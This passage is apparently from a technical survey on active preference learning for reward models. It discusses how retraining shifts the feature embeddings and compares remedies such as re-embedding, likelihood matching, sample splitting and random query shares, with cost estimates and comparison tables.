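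Recomputing the embeddings costs far less than the labels. If a prompt and response together have 500 tokens, the 20,000 responses in 10,000 pairs come to 10 million tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, so a nine-billion-weight model needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second finishes in ten minutes, which costs about 67 cents at $4 an hour. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the labels cost $13,000.

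Building and inverting the matrix takes even less. With 4,096 features, summing 10,000 outer products and inverting the result takes a few hundred billion operations, or about a second.

Re-embedding all the labelled pairs after every retraining costs far more than doing it once. If raters label 100 pairs per round for 100 rounds, the model re-embeds about 505,000 pairs in total, which costs $34 and takes about eight hours on one GPU. This is still only about 0.25% of the labelling cost. Retraining the whole model on the same pairs takes roughly three times as much computation for each pass over the data, so anyone with enough computing power to retrain also has enough to re-embed. If the backbone is frozen and only the head is trained, re-embedding takes well under a second.

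Re-embedding updates the matrix to match the current features, but it doesn't change which questions raters answered. In the three-pair example from the previous section, raters have labeled pairs a and b 500 times each and never labeled c. The standard deviation of c's score gap is 0.013 under the stale matrix and 1.07 under the re-embedded one. The greedy rule would keep choosing a and b with the stale matrix, but with the re-embedded matrix c's gain is more than 100 times a's, so the rule immediately chooses c. Collecting 100 labels on c reduces its standard deviation to 0.20.

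Re-embedding therefore works best when some of the budget remains. It does not fix the overconfidence in the previous section's coin-flip example, where the features and θ are fit to the same answers.

The plain D-opt rule of Shen and colleagues avoids most of the problem because it keeps no record of earlier labels. It did well despite ignoring them, perhaps because their shortcut evaluates pairs against the whole pool of about 20,000, which outweighs the few thousand labelled pairs.

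### Likelihood matching

Re-embedding the old pairs requires storing them. *Neural Linear Bandits* (Zahavy and Mannor, 2019) considers a learner that can store only a few examples and must carry over information from the rest through the matrix. The paper's method, likelihood matching, looks for a new matrix that gives the stored examples the same uncertainty in the new features as they had in the old features under the old matrix.

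For comparisons, let sⱼ² be the variance of stored pair j's score gap under the old model, and zⱼ its feature difference under the new one. The method solves

minimise Σⱼ (zⱼᵀAzⱼ − sⱼ²)² over all matrices A with no negative eigenvalues,

and uses A in place of H⁻¹. The objective is an ordinary least-squares problem in the entries of A, and the condition on the eigenvalues makes it a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimisation.

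If retraining multiplies every embedding by the same invertible matrix Q, then A = (Qᵀ)⁻¹H⁻¹Q⁻¹ matches every variance exactly. Zahavy and Mannor prove that under essentially this condition the learner gets the same estimate as if it had kept all its data. They concede that the proof's assumption that the reward is exactly linear in every version of the features "defeats the purpose of using neural networks".

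With any other kind of drift, the solution may be very inaccurate. Suppose the learner in the three-pair example has stored a and b, whose old variances zᵀV⁻¹z are both 2. Many matrices A reproduce these two values in the new features, and they give c a variance anywhere between 2.4 and 571. Re-embedding gives 287. Storing c as well doesn't help, because its old variance of 0.04 is no longer right, and no valid A reproduces all three values.

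The problem is just as underdetermined in practice. Zahavy and Mannor used 50 features and 100 stored examples per action, which gave at most 100 equations for the 1,275 distinct entries of A. The result therefore depends heavily on where the optimisation starts. Nabati and colleagues start from the previous matrix, which in effect assumes that the features have not changed much.

#### Results

Zahavy and Mannor tested the method on ten datasets, averaging 50 runs on each. It beat the same learner without likelihood matching on eight datasets and a learner with unlimited memory on four. On the Statlog data, the versions that did not carry over the matrix made a burst of mistakes after every retraining, because they explored poor actions again from the beginning. The method solves one program per action, and each took 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop.

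Nabati and colleagues replaced the exact solution with one gradient step per training step, after which they set any negative eigenvalues to zero. This made the method fast enough to run after every observation. In the comparison above, it performed about as well as the method with unlimited memory.

Likelihood matching is rarely necessary for preference datasets, because the original text can be stored and re-embedded. The text of 10,000 pairs takes up about 40 megabytes. Even the roughly 26 million pairs that Skywork used would fit on one disk, and re-embedding them once with a nine-billion-weight model would take about 430 GPU-hours and cost about $1,700. Likelihood matching could be worthwhile for a company that learns from a continuous stream of user choices, or one that has to delete users' conversations. The company would then need a version that handles thousands of features, where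 A has millions of entries.

### Small batches and frequent retraining

If developers retrain after every small batch, they choose each pair using features that are only slightly out of date. Frequent retraining helped the D-optimal rules of Shen and colleagues, although their experiment does not show that fresher features were the reason.

Frequent retraining is more demanding when developers fine-tune the whole model. Asghari and colleagues compared two schedules for retraining both the reward model and the language model. In the periodic schedule, they trained new models from the original starting point after every 400 batches of 64 choices. They note that shorter periods improve results but require training more models, until the computation becomes burdensome. In the online schedule, they updated the existing models on each new batch.

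The cost of retraining the reward model alone is easier to justify when people supply the labels. Retraining from scratch after each of the 313 batches in a 20,000-choice run, with one pass over the data each time, takes about 160 GPU-hours, or $630 under the assumptions above. Labels from people would cost about $26,000. The raters' waiting time is a bigger concern. A team like the one described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* would label 64 pairs in about an hour, and by the end of the run a single GPU would need about an hour to retrain on all 20,000 pairs. Adding GPUs, or choosing a second batch with slightly older features, would keep the raters busy.

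A less visible drawback of incremental updates is that uncertainty estimates can still depend on old embeddings. Asghari and colleagues estimate uncertainty with 100 small heads on the shared backbone, and choose the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the heads. After each batch, they update the backbone, then freeze it and take a step on each head. Each step uses only the newest 64 choices, so what the heads learned from earlier choices remains in weights fitted to older embeddings, much like the old features in a stale matrix. The run still did very well, which suggests that the heads tolerate slow drift, but there was no run with refitted heads for comparison.

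They also report that replacing the linear head with a small nonlinear one did not improve the algorithms that used a single reward estimate. If this holds generally, a developer who trains the whole backbone can apply optimal design directly to its output, without the extra hidden layers that Shen and colleagues needed for a frozen backbone.

#### When to close a batch

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) bases the batch size on the determinant of the information matrix. The algorithm collects candidate pairs until including all of them would increase the determinant by a fixed factor 1 + C. It then picks pairs greedily by D-optimality until they reach the determinant that all the candidates would have given. Raters can answer the whole batch in parallel, and often need to answer fewer questions than there are candidates. On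 a simulated cart-and-pole task with synthetic preferences, the method matched training on the true reward and needed far fewer queries than the version without optimal design.

The bound on the number of batches grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but much faster with the number of features. For 10,000 candidate pairs, feature vectors of length at most 1 and a rule that closes a batch when the determinant doubles, the bound is about 470 batches with 64 features and about 7,300 with 4,096. The determinant is the product of d eigenvalues, one per feature, so small gains in many directions can double it. Closing a batch only when the determinant has grown by a larger factor, 1 + C, gives fewer batches, but the regret bound grows with √(1 + C).

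This rule assumes fixed features, so it does not account for drift. After each retraining, a developer could also use unlabelled pairs to run the principal-angle comparison described earlier. If the old and new features span nearly the same score gaps, the next batch can be larger.

### Splitting the labels

Sample splitting uses one set of labels to learn the features φ and a separate set to estimate θ. Unlike the remedies so far, it restores the premise that φ is fixed before labelling.

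1. Label a set of pairs, chosen in any way, and train the whole reward model on them.
2. Freeze everything below the final linear step and embed the pool.
3. Compute a design on these features, using the trained model's predictions for p.
4. Collect new labels for the chosen pairs and fit θ to those labels alone.

Given the first set of labels, φ is a fixed function that the second set did not influence. The predictions p also come from the first set, so the design can use them and still meet the requirement that the pairs are chosen before anyone sees their labels. Splitting also removes the false certainty in the coin-flip example. When the weights are fitted to 125 new labels, the memorised feature gets a weight near zero instead of 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

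*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* repeats questions for a related purpose, but the repeats protect only the estimate of θ, since the embeddings are frozen from the start.

The drawback is that the first set of labels, which trains the features, no longer helps estimate θ. If half the budget goes to each set, the standard deviation of every score gap is 41% higher than if all the labels were used for θ. If a fifth goes to the features and four fifths to θ, it is only 12% higher, but the backbone learns from fewer labels and its features may fit preferences less well. None of the works discussed here measures this trade-off for reward models.

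Swapping the roles of the two sets and averaging the two resulting models might recover some of the lost information, but it introduces dependence when the design is adaptive. The answers in the first set influence which pairs go into the second, so features trained on the second set are not independent of the first. Avoiding this requires choosing the pairs in both sets without regard to the answers, which gives up the adaptive design.

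Training the backbone on existing preference data leaves all the new labels for estimating θ. The *RewardUQ* results described earlier support this split, but features learned from general preferences may not suit the new domain.

Splitting the data restores the form of the guarantee, but the guarantee is still not useful because the confidence bound needs an impractical number of labels and assumes that the reward is linear in φ. In practice, a developer gains error bars that are not made too narrow by training the features on the same labels.

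### Keeping the backbone frozen

Freezing the backbone removes most or all of the drift, but it also limits accuracy in a way that more labels cannot fix. The *DiT-Reward* results suggest that the loss can be substantial. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative, low-noise embeddings. They leave open whether the embeddings that best capture human values differ from those best for generating text, and whether reward training should start from an earlier layer.

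Developers can also freeze the backbone only while they collect labels, then fine-tune the whole model, as Kveton and colleagues do with ADPO. The labels remain valid because a rater's choice doesn't depend on the model's features. But the design may not suit the final features, and by then the labeling budget is spent. Developers could hold back about a tenth of the labels until after a trial fine-tuning run, then use them on pairs that the earlier labels cover poorly under the new features.

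### Gradient features and random queries

A design on gradient features also accounts for small changes in the embeddings, but these features become outdated too, because the gradients change as the weights change.

Nabati and colleagues included two algorithms in their comparison that accumulate gradient features for the whole network without recomputing them. These scored 0.556 and 0.581 on average, while the last-layer method that also never recomputed its features scored 0.832. The researchers suggest that exploring over all the weights makes the problem harder. The test used small networks and numerical rewards, but it gives no reason to prefer gradient features unless one also recomputes them after each retraining.

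Random queries offer a simpler protection. In the three-pair example, the original design splits its queries evenly between pairs a and b. The developer could replace part of that design with uniformly random choices from the pool.

| Share of labels chosen at random | D-efficiency if the features stay the same | D-efficiency if they change | Variance of c if they change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.11 | 287 |
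| 10% | 0.97 | 0.35 | 27 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.57 | 9.7 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.89 | 3.0 |

Choosing 10% of the labels at random loses 3% of the efficiency if nothing changes, and cuts c's variance tenfold if the features change as in the example. The random labels can also be used to check for a nonlinear reward, as described earlier. They protect less in a large pool, where a small random sample will usually miss a rare kind of pair. Spreading them across topics or sources would help with the kinds a developer can name in advance.

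### Matching remedies to training regimes

A developer who fine-tunes the whole model could reasonably start by combining re-embedding with a random share, which together take little computation and few labels, and then add a split if trustworthy error bars matter more than accuracy.

| Remedy | (a) Frozen backbone, linear head | (b) Frozen backbone, trained head | (c) Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
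| Re-embed all labelled pairs | Unnecessary, since only p changes | Worth doing every round, in under a second | Worth doing every round, in minutes |
| Likelihood matching | Unnecessary | Only if the stored embeddings must go | Only if the old pairs must go |
| Small batches | Keeps p up to date | Cheap, and helped in tests | Limited by retraining time |
| Split the labels | Unnecessary, since φ is already fixed | Costs labels, but gives honest error bars | Costs labels, unless existing data can train the backbone |
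| Freeze the features | Already the case | Freezing the head's lower layers gives (a) | Gives (a) or (b), with lower accuracy |
| Gradient features | Identical to the last-layer features | Practical, if recomputed | Too large in plain form |
| Random share of queries | Guards against a nonlinear reward | Also guards against drift in the head | Most useful here, where drift is largest |
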